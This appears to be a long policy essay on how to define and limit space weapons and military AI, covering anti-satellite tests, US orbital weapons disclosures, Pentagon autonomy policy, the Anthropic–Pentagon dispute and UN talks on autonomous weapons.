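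This definition depends on what an object was built or converted to do. It would cover an orbital interceptor and an orbital jammer but leave out GPS, because nobody built GPS to destroy or disrupt anything. It would also leave out a repair satellite unless its owner converted it for attack, which might take only new instructions from the ground. In 2026, the UN group on autonomous weapons chose to look at what a system can do, which avoids arguments about intention. The same approach in space would cover the repair satellite as well as the weapon.

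The draft had a larger gap. A missile launched from the ground is never "placed" in space, so the ban on placement would not have stopped a state from building or testing one. Four countries have destroyed satellites of their own in this way. China hit an old weather satellite in January 2007. The United States shot down a failing spy satellite in February 2008, the same month Russia and China presented their draft. *War in space?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk, follows both events. Washington said it acted because the satellite's toxic fuel was dangerous, so by its own account it was not testing a weapon. India carried out a test in March 2019, and Russia did so in November 2021.

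US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track on the day of the Russian test. Seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes what followed. In April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. That December, the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it. About three dozen countries have since made the pledge themselves.

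The pledge restricts an act, so it doesn't have to define a space weapon. Whether a government calls its missile an interceptor, a scientific rocket or a safety measure doesn't matter, because other countries can see the wreckage in orbit. But the pledge still leaves states free to build the missiles, to test them without hitting a satellite, and to jam or ram satellites from orbit. Delegates at the UN called it insufficient, and any American administration can drop it.

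In 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from testing. The following year, President Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. More recently, two congressional resolutions supporting the 2022 UN vote lapsed, and the Lowy Institute's analysis found no later bill that would make the pledge binding.

In July 2026, the American delegate told the UN working group that the Outer Space Treaty was "essential and sufficient" and that banning whole technologies would not work, according to the Lowy Institute. The delegate instead put forward seven proposals on how states should behave in orbit. The repair satellite is the best argument for this view, because a ban on everything that can disable a satellite would also ban the machines that can fix one. The argument is much weaker for orbital interceptors, which few people would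 confuse with anything else. It does not apply to destructive missile tests, yet none of the seven proposals mentioned the American pledge not to conduct them.

A Lowy Institute article suggests that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little. The Russian-Chinese draft would stop the orbital interceptors that the United States wants. The test pledge restricts missile tests of the kind that Russia and China have run, and the United States gives up little by it because it has not destroyed a satellite since 2008. This seems to explain the stalemate better than the difficulty of defining a weapon does, though that difficulty gives both sides a respectable reason to refuse.

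### Golden Dome and the disclosures of 2026

Golden Dome is the American missile-defence programme that made the dispute urgent. President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to pursue space-based interceptors in January 2025 and presented the full plan that May. An interceptor in orbit could in principle hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads or decoys. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes and is out of range of any given launch site for most of that time, so the defender needs a great many interceptors to keep a few in range. *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, says the Congressional Budget Office has estimated that the parts in space could cost as much as $542 billion over twenty years. In May 2025, Russia and China named Golden Dome as the threat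 that their treaty would stop.

On 14 September 2026, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the country already had "on-orbit space control weapons" capable of defending its forces. In American doctrine, space control means securing the use of space for one's own forces and denying it to an enemy, and it includes both offensive and defensive operations. Officials have not revealed what the weapons are, how many there are, when they were launched or whether the spacecraft have other jobs.

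No American official had acknowledged US weapons in space before, according to *US has on-orbit space control weapons*, an analysis by Secure World Foundation, a group that works on the safe use of space. Officials had instead spoken of space systems with "counterspace" potential. Victoria Samson and Almudena Azcárate Ortega, who wrote the analysis, think the weapons are probably jammers or devices that send false signals, because the United States has avoided attacks that create debris. China and Russia are thought to have jammers in orbit too. If this guess is right, the hardware may be fairly ordinary, and the United States crossed the old line partly by starting to call its own satellites weapons.

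Samson and Azcárate Ortega explain that placing these weapons in orbit does not break the Outer Space Treaty, but using one could break the UN Charter's ban on force. In *Expert Backgrounder*, Schmitt (2026) outlines the law on placement and use.

China urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space (Baptista, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*, Reuters, 2026) and warned against making space a "battlefield" (CBS News, *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). Russia's foreign ministry complained that Washington had ignored the possible consequences. Both governments accused the United States of fuelling an arms race and called for space to stay free of weapons (Ynet, *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space*, 2026).

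China tested an orbital weapon of its own in October, only weeks after its protest. The Pentagon confirmed the test on 1 December (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*), and Trump told reporters the same day, "We test weapons in space." On 5 December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to hide it. One of the sources who first described the test to Reuters said that the weapon was part of a system for hitting another satellite with a missile or projectile. *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (Arete News, 2026) describes it as a missile-defence weapon. Both descriptions may fit the same device, since an interceptor that can hit a missile in space can also threaten a satellite.

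### Did the distinction hold anything back?

West argued in 2024 that the distinction between military satellites and space weapons had failed, because it normalised the militarization of space "in ways that encourage weaponization". In West's account, governments treated military satellites as peaceful, so armed forces could plan their operations around them and came to depend on them. The Gulf War showed other countries how useful the satellites were. About ten years later, an American commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned of a space "Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack on satellites that the country could no longer easily fight without. Military doctrine came to call for constant access to space and the ability to deny it to others, and denying access requires weapons or something very like them. By 2024, about 30 states operated military satellites and at least 12 had military units for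 defending their assets in space.

The American announcement fits this account well. The day after Meink spoke, General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said that its weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". In such an attack, a satellite might find a ship and pass its position to a missile crew. The weapons therefore seem to be meant at least partly for attacking an enemy's support satellites, which were acceptable under the old line.

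The early history fits West's argument less well. West's essay dates the first weapons tests to 1958, and the Soviet Union was testing orbital interceptors within about ten years, when armies did not yet depend on satellites as American forces did in 1991. Dependence can help explain why more countries wanted such weapons later, but it cannot explain why the superpowers first wanted them. It is also unclear what rule would have worked better. A ban on all military satellites would have removed the ones that let the superpowers count each other's missiles, and West accepts that military space programmes helped with arms control.

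The opposing view is that the distinction produced decades of restraint. Gleason and Hays wanted the United States to reconsider whether to field space weapons, so they had little reason to exaggerate the success of arms control. Yet they wrote in 2020 that countries had tested and deployed weapons in space but had so far refrained from using them there for hostile purposes. They also recalled that advocates of restraint had won the last big American debate on the subject, in the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *Preserving Normative Restraint in Outer Space* (2026) credits norms with keeping space free of conflict.

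The restraint was real, but factors other than a norm can explain much of it. Effective space weapons were hard to build, and the countries best able to build them had the most satellites to lose. Hays told the 2002 conference about "realists" in the American military who saw little to gain from space weapons, partly because such weapons would endanger the satellites that their own forces used for targeting and support. The United States also had a practical reason to avoid creating wreckage in orbits that it uses every day. It is also uncertain how long the restraint lasted, because officials have not said when they put the weapons into orbit.

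While few rivals could threaten American satellites, dependence on them probably gave Washington a reason to avoid starting a contest in orbit. After China fielded anti-satellite missiles and Russia tested its own weapons, the same dependence probably became a reason to arm. The line between militarization and weaponization described the first period fairly accurately, but there is not much evidence that it caused the restraint. West is right that the line did nothing to slow the growing dependence on satellites that later gave states a reason to cross it.

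West's proposals are milder than the diagnosis. West accepts that states will keep using space for military purposes, and proposes norms of behaviour, a halt to destructive missile tests, and separating military from civilian systems where possible. Many supporters of the old distinction could agree to all of these.

### The narrow rules that lasted

The most durable rules name a specific weapon or act. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, though states have interpreted that ban narrowly. From the late 1960s until the early 1980s, the Soviet Union fielded a system that could send a nuclear warhead partway around the Earth, then slow it so that it fell on its target. The Soviet Union argued that this was lawful because the warhead never completed an orbit, and the United States agreed.

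The present dispute is over a 2024 warning by American officials that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon it could place in orbit to attack satellites. A nuclear explosion there would damage satellites regardless of who owned them and could spoil whole regions of orbit for a long time. Russia denied having any such plan. That April, it vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. It argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space, but did not claim that the treaty allowed nuclear ones in orbit. An accused state's denying the act without disputing the rule is a good sign for the rule. However, the article that contains the ban provides no means of checking compliance, as GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026)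 points out, so the denial has not settled the matter.

The ban also covers "other" weapons of mass destruction, which the treaty does not define. Russia is reportedly developing a "zone-effect" weapon against Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites. The weapon would damage satellites across a region of orbit. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* considers whether it would count as a weapon of mass destruction, since it could arguably have the same effects in space as a nuclear one. If it does not count, the treaty bans a nuclear weapon but allows a conventional one that could do similar damage.

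The superpowers' promise not to interfere with satellites that monitor arms treaties was also specific, but it depended on the treaties that contained it. New START, the last American-Russian agreement limiting long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The pledge against destructive missile tests is only four years old and is not part of a treaty. China has rejected it. The pledge covers only missiles launched from Earth, so it would not have applied to China's October 2026 test even if China had accepted it. Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft.

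## The view that existing law is the only line needed

On the view that existing law is enough, armed forces may use AI for anything they could lawfully do without it, and for nothing else. No rule depends on which AI systems are weapons, so there is no need to settle that question. A commander who may lawfully bomb a headquarters may use software to find it, rank it and steer a munition into it, but a computer's recommendation does not permit the bombing of a hospital that would otherwise be unlawful.

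The United States has built its purchasing policy on this view. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Any lawful use is the contract standard under which a military may use an AI model for everything the law allows. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", so a supplier could not rule out weapons work in its terms of service. The strategy makes no use of a boundary between support and weapons. One of its seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is roughly the targeting cycle.)

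The White House went further in June. In the memorandum NSPM-11, Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though temporary exceptions are allowed.

Some governments take a similar position on international law. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the UN group on autonomous weapons considered four options: a new legal instrument, a non-binding declaration, adapting existing instruments, and affirming that existing law is enough. Russia has long favoured the last option, and the United States has opposed a binding treaty. The American delegate who defended the Outer Space Treaty as sufficient made the same argument about space.

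This position resembles the reading of "peaceful purposes" as "non-aggressive", which also leaves the limits to general law. It has a stronger legal basis, though, because the law of war contains detailed rules on choosing and attacking targets, while the UN Charter gives little guidance on how to run a satellite.

The Phalanx naval gun supports the case against a special legal category for autonomous weapons. The US Navy put it into service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. It detects incoming threats, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that armed forces have mostly used such systems against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. A ban on weapons that select their own targets would need an exemption for the Phalanx. Existing law doesn't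 need one because the legality of each attack depends on its circumstances. It would permit using the gun to shoot down a missile at sea and might well forbid firing it at vehicles in a crowded city.

### What the law of war demands

Three rules matter most. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Sari treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have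 joined the treaty.

These rules already apply to software that recommends targets. If a program recommends attacking a building as a headquarters, the officer must still check, as far as feasible, that it is one, and then estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. The same duties apply when the tip comes from an informer or an aerial photograph. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) criticizes how armed forces use such software but agrees that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets, whatever technology they use.

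The rules are harder to apply to a munition that searches for its own target. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law allows the target, and identifying the particular person or object to attack. An operator who sends a weapon to look for tanks cannot finish the last part before launch, because nobody yet knows which tank the weapon will find. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must fulfill it completely before launch. Many searching weapons would presumably be hard to use lawfully on the ICRC's reading, whereas Sari's allows the weapon to do part of the checking. A contract for "any lawful use" does not settle which reading applies, so in practice the military's own lawyers choose.

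### Legal reviews and the software they can miss

Article 36 of the same protocol is meant to identify unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey say this duty, too, arguably binds states outside the protocol. The Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons under its own policies.

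A program that ranks buildings as targets may never undergo a legal weapons review. Sari treats autonomous weapons as weapons in law and distinguishes them from decision-support systems. A defence ministry that follows this distinction could buy targeting software as ordinary information technology. The words "means or method of warfare" are broad enough to cover such software, and Assaad and Dorsey want reviews to apply them that broadly. But each state decides what to review, and no international body checks its decision.

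Even when lawyers review a system, it may change afterwards. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it, and it later took on targeting functions. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that such a change should trigger a new review. Frequent updates make the problem worse. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to examine each one.

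A review can also approve a system that causes great harm in use. Assaad and Dorsey think that Israel's Gospel could in principle pass one, as could Lavender, which lists suspected fighters. In their view, the main problem is how the Israeli military used the systems, particularly how quickly they produced targets and how many. Supporters of existing law can fairly reply that the rules on precautions cover this because they govern each attack, but those rules work only if officers have enough time to follow them.

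### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon adds its own safeguards to the law in Directive 3000.09. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapons must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from the operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

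Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are several kinds of autonomous weapons, including operator-supervised ones like the Phalanx that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official said when the current version came out (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy when the 2012 version was in force. Yet in June 2026 an official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's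 AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have meant only that people decide when to use these weapons. If the phrase has its usual meaning, the statement is wrong, because the directive sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved.

The rule also doesn't specify how much judgment it requires. According to Just Security, this vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon is used. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both ship defences and drones, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

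The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon system, so it seems not to cover the ranked list of buildings. An Article 36 review may not cover the list either. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes. The organization also wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

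Trump's deadline for an updated directive was 3 September 2026. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to assess.

These safeguards also depend on people to carry them out. The directive relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to evaluate weapons and approve test plans for major programmes. From May 2025, Hegseth cut that office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, although staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The January strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to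 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). These developments should worry anyone who thinks existing law is enough provided the Pentagon applies it carefully.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States took the same approach internationally when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not. Endorsing states accept that they should carry out legal reviews, test systems for well-defined uses, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

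The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But it bans nothing, creates no legal duty and provides no means of checking compliance. Its standing in Washington is now uncertain because neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's memorandum mentions it, and the memorandum rescinded the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI.

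### Who decides what is lawful

Supporters of this view also argue from accountability that elected governments, not software suppliers, should decide how a country fights. Trump's memorandum describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to the forces in the field. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If a supplier could restrict a model during a war, it could veto operations for which it would never have to answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that this concern was part of the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to bar the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

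The accountability argument is a strong one against leaving such decisions to companies, but it does not show that existing law is enough. Congress is also elected, so if it forbade a particular use of AI, elected officials would still be making the decision. The argument is about who should draw the line, and someone who accepts it completely can still want a new one.

The main objection is that the user decides what "lawful" means. A military's own lawyers usually judge whether a planned strike is legal, often from secret information, and courts seldom review the result. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a policy that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security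 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

Defenders can reply that the same is true of artillery, and that armies have commanders, military courts and legislators to correct them. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is legally correct but less reassuring as a way of finding mistakes. After a bad strike, investigators would need records, held by the military, of what the software recommended and how closely anyone checked it.

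### Military need and the pace of change

The other main argument is that limits would lead to more deaths and lost battles. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior American defence leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A state that gave up a useful weapon while its rivals kept theirs would make its own soldiers less safe and might not protect any civilians.

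The argument from military need is strongest for defences like the Phalanx, where waiting for a person to decide could mean losing the ship. It is weaker for a list of buildings to strike, when there is time for a person to review it. Armies already accept limits that an unscrupulous enemy may ignore, including distinction and proportionality, so military need can be a reason to reject a badly drawn restriction, but not every restriction.

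Critics add that the law is falling behind AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, made this argument and said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war in Iran. The law required the military to do everything feasible to verify the target of each attack, but the lawyers who wrote that rule in the 1970s did not have to define what is feasible at that pace.

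The best reply is that general rules stay useful longer than detailed ones. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy could be out of date in six months. That is a much bigger problem for a rule that names a particular technology than for a rule against attacking civilians. Trump's memorandum also requires a yearly review of Directive 3000.09.

Legislators can update the law where general rules leave gaps. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved new rules in the summer of 2026. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into statute and require the Pentagon to report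 incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill does not define appropriate judgment, so it would turn the Pentagon's vague standard into law without making it clearer. The nuclear provision, however, would forbid a specific use of AI, which implies that the existing rules are not enough for at least one decision.

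## The view that the line belongs at weapons that act without a human

Many governments, and at least one leading AI company, accept nearly all military uses of AI but want one limit beyond existing law, which is that weapons should not select and engage targets without a human. On this view, an army may use AI to read intelligence, plan supplies and even steer a missile, as long as a person chose the missile's target.

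Supporters disagree about whether the limit should be permanent. Some think machines are not yet good enough at choosing targets. Others think a machine should not make that choice however good it becomes. The two groups can support the same rule today, but they would disagree about a weapon that passed every test.

### Not reliable enough yet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this line on grounds of reliability in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing the company to accept "any lawful use" of its models. He lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude, Anthropic's model, and objects to none of them. He also calls partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence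 of democracy. He rules out only fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets.

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is temporary. He writes that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. Such weapons would also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, which suggests that it does not consider these weapons wrong in principle. The Pentagon had not accepted the offer at the time of Amodei's statement.

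This argument has the advantage of not depending on a particular moral theory, since no commander wants a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle. But Amodei does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. A single figure would be hard to set, because a weapon that rarely makes mistakes in an empty desert might make many in a town, and the soldiers it would replace make mistakes too. Someone also has to judge the test results, and at the Pentagon much of that work falls to the test office whose staff Hegseth cut.

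The argument also concerns only frontier AI, so it has little bearing on a radar-guided gun from 1980 or the small image-recognition program inside a munition. It is a good reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons for now, but a weaker reason for a general ban on them.

### Objections that better machines would not answer

In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The argument seems to be that only a person should decide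 to kill another person, because only a person can understand what that means and hold back, so the objection would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target.

A critic can reply that if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, requiring a human would lead to more civilian deaths. Artillery crews also fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone. Defenders can answer that somebody still decided to shell that place at that time, but they have to accept that their rule might lead to those additional deaths. The moral objection is most persuasive when a weapon picks out individual people, and much less so when it picks out incoming missiles.

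The legal objection starts with the law of war, which binds people. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft affirms that the law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that people who use autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, they can't easily judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. Better image recognition doesn't solve this problem, because a weapon could identify every tank correctly without its user knowing that one was parked beside a school. Limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time would help, so this objection is a better argument for strict conditions of use than for a complete ban.

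Some of the ICRC's other arguments depend more on reliability. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This argument would weaken if machines could recognize surrender. The ICRC also warns that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. These dangers would probably grow as the weapons became better and cheaper.

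### The two-tier proposal

Most treaty proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude such a treaty by 2026. According to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, his proposed treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

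Supporters of two tiers disagree about what the first tier should ban. The UN and the ICRC want to ban weapons whose effects the user cannot predict, as well as weapons that target people. The Geneva talks have long considered banning only weapons that do not comply with existing law (Al-Monitor, 2026). This narrower ban would forbid nothing new. Critics make the same complaint about reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" in space law. The narrower ban might still be useful if it made states agree on what the law already rules out, but a ban on weapons that target people would clearly add a new prohibition.

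The ICRC has drafted wording for that ban, which would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the pattern its sensors are set to detect, represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would remain legal, even though it would probably kill the crews. This exception is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine should never decide to kill. The practical case for it is stronger, because a tank is much easier to tell from a bus than a fighter is from a farmer.

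### The UN expert group's text

The UN group, the GGE on LAWS, works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The group's December 2025 draft shows what two tiers could look like in practice. Its definition covers any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can find and attack targets by itself, even if a person set the target parameters.

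The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, for example by learning during the attack. Operators should be able to switch it off in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

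Later drafts dropped some of this. The December version would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking military objects, but the July 2026 version contained neither that limit nor a ban on targeting people. The ICRC objected to both omissions but called the text a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations.

On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph on manufacturing. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. The chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland's first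 impression was that the text still followed the two-tier approach.

The group adopted its report the next day, but its members disagreed about the text's purpose. Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, it also said that references to human control did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC wanted the same text to be the basis for a treaty.

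### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's parties took up the text at a Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". On Saturday 21 November, a day late, the parties agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this. States will decide only afterwards whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

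The outcome fell well short of what most governments wanted. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

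The Swiss description has some basis, because the group's previous task was to formulate "elements" of an instrument and now it is supposed to produce the instrument itself. But the description is generous, because any state that dislikes the result can still block it, and Russia has already shown that it will object to a single word.

The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and its votes have been much more favourable to new rules. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria tabled with 43 co-sponsors, according to the ICRC. A later General Assembly resolution, 80/57, called on the convention's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". These resolutions cannot oblige anyone to negotiate. The majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as many states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but Russia, China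 and the United States never joined that treaty.

### Air-defence guns, loitering munitions and drones that lose their link

Distinguishing between selecting a target and engaging it helps in applying the line to real weapons. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes a process in which sensors collect data, software analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the data meet certain conditions. No person takes part within the "envelope" of time and space in which this happens. In these terms, the weapon selects a target when its software determines which object meets the conditions, and engages it when it applies force. Human control then depends largely on the size of the envelope and on whether anyone can still interrupt the process.

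**Air-defence guns.** The Phalanx naval gun selects and engages its own targets, so a simple ban would cover it, but the two-tier proposal would permit it under conditions. The ICRC lists missiles among the targets that are military by nature, and the gun defends a small area for a short time. The crew exercises most of its control beforehand, when it decides whether the surrounding waters are clear enough of civilian traffic to switch the gun on. Few supporters of the line seem to want such guns banned, so their objection is to machines selecting certain targets in certain places, rather than to all machine selection.

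Loitering munitions circle over an area before they attack. With some, an operator watches a video feed, selects a target such as a vehicle, and orders the attack. Others could search a valley for two hours and strike any military radar that switches on. The machine then selects the target, although a person chose the valley, the length of the search and the type of target.

On 4 September, the UN chair addressed the cases in between by explaining that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. An officer who orders an attack on six vehicles he has seen at a crossroads would therefore be choosing the targets, while an order to attack "armoured vehicles in this valley" would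 leave that choice to the weapon.

A munition that can work with or without an operator choosing its targets counts as autonomous under the chair's capability test, as the Patriot does, even when an operator picks every target. The extra burden should be small in that case, because the operator already supplies much of the judgement that the rules require. The ICRC's proposals would allow the radar-hunting munition, with limits on its use, but would ban a version that searched for people.

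**Some drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link.** With "last mile" software like the Ukrainian module, the pilot typically marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks its image and steers the drone towards the vehicle if the link fails.

If the pilot marked the vehicle before the link failed, a person selected the target and ordered the attack, and the software only completes it. The pilot can no longer call the drone off if an ambulance pulls up beside the vehicle, but nobody can call back an artillery shell either. When the drone flies alone for only seconds, this use seems clearly acceptable under the line, and Amodei's approval of the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine presumably covers it. It would be harder to defend if the drone flew alone for ten minutes, because the pilot's knowledge of the scene would be out of date by the time it struck.

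The case is harder if the drone loses sight of the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle drives behind some trees and the software locks onto a similar one on the other side. The software has now selected a target, and the pilot may never find out. A drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked anything and then looks for a target by itself is plainly an autonomous weapon. A good rule would therefore allow the software to follow the marked target but require it to abandon the attack if it loses that target. The December draft could accommodate this rule because it accepts self-destruction or self-deactivation as an alternative to an operator's off switch.

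### Can a button satisfy the rule?

Critics of the line argue that an army can satisfy it by adding a human who does almost nothing. An operator might see one picture of each proposed target, have ten seconds to respond, and approve every one. Because a person intervenes before each attack, the weapon is not autonomous under the usual definitions, so the rules for autonomous weapons, including those on human judgement, do not apply to it. The UN draft could therefore require more care with a weapon that acts alone than with one whose operator approves every target.

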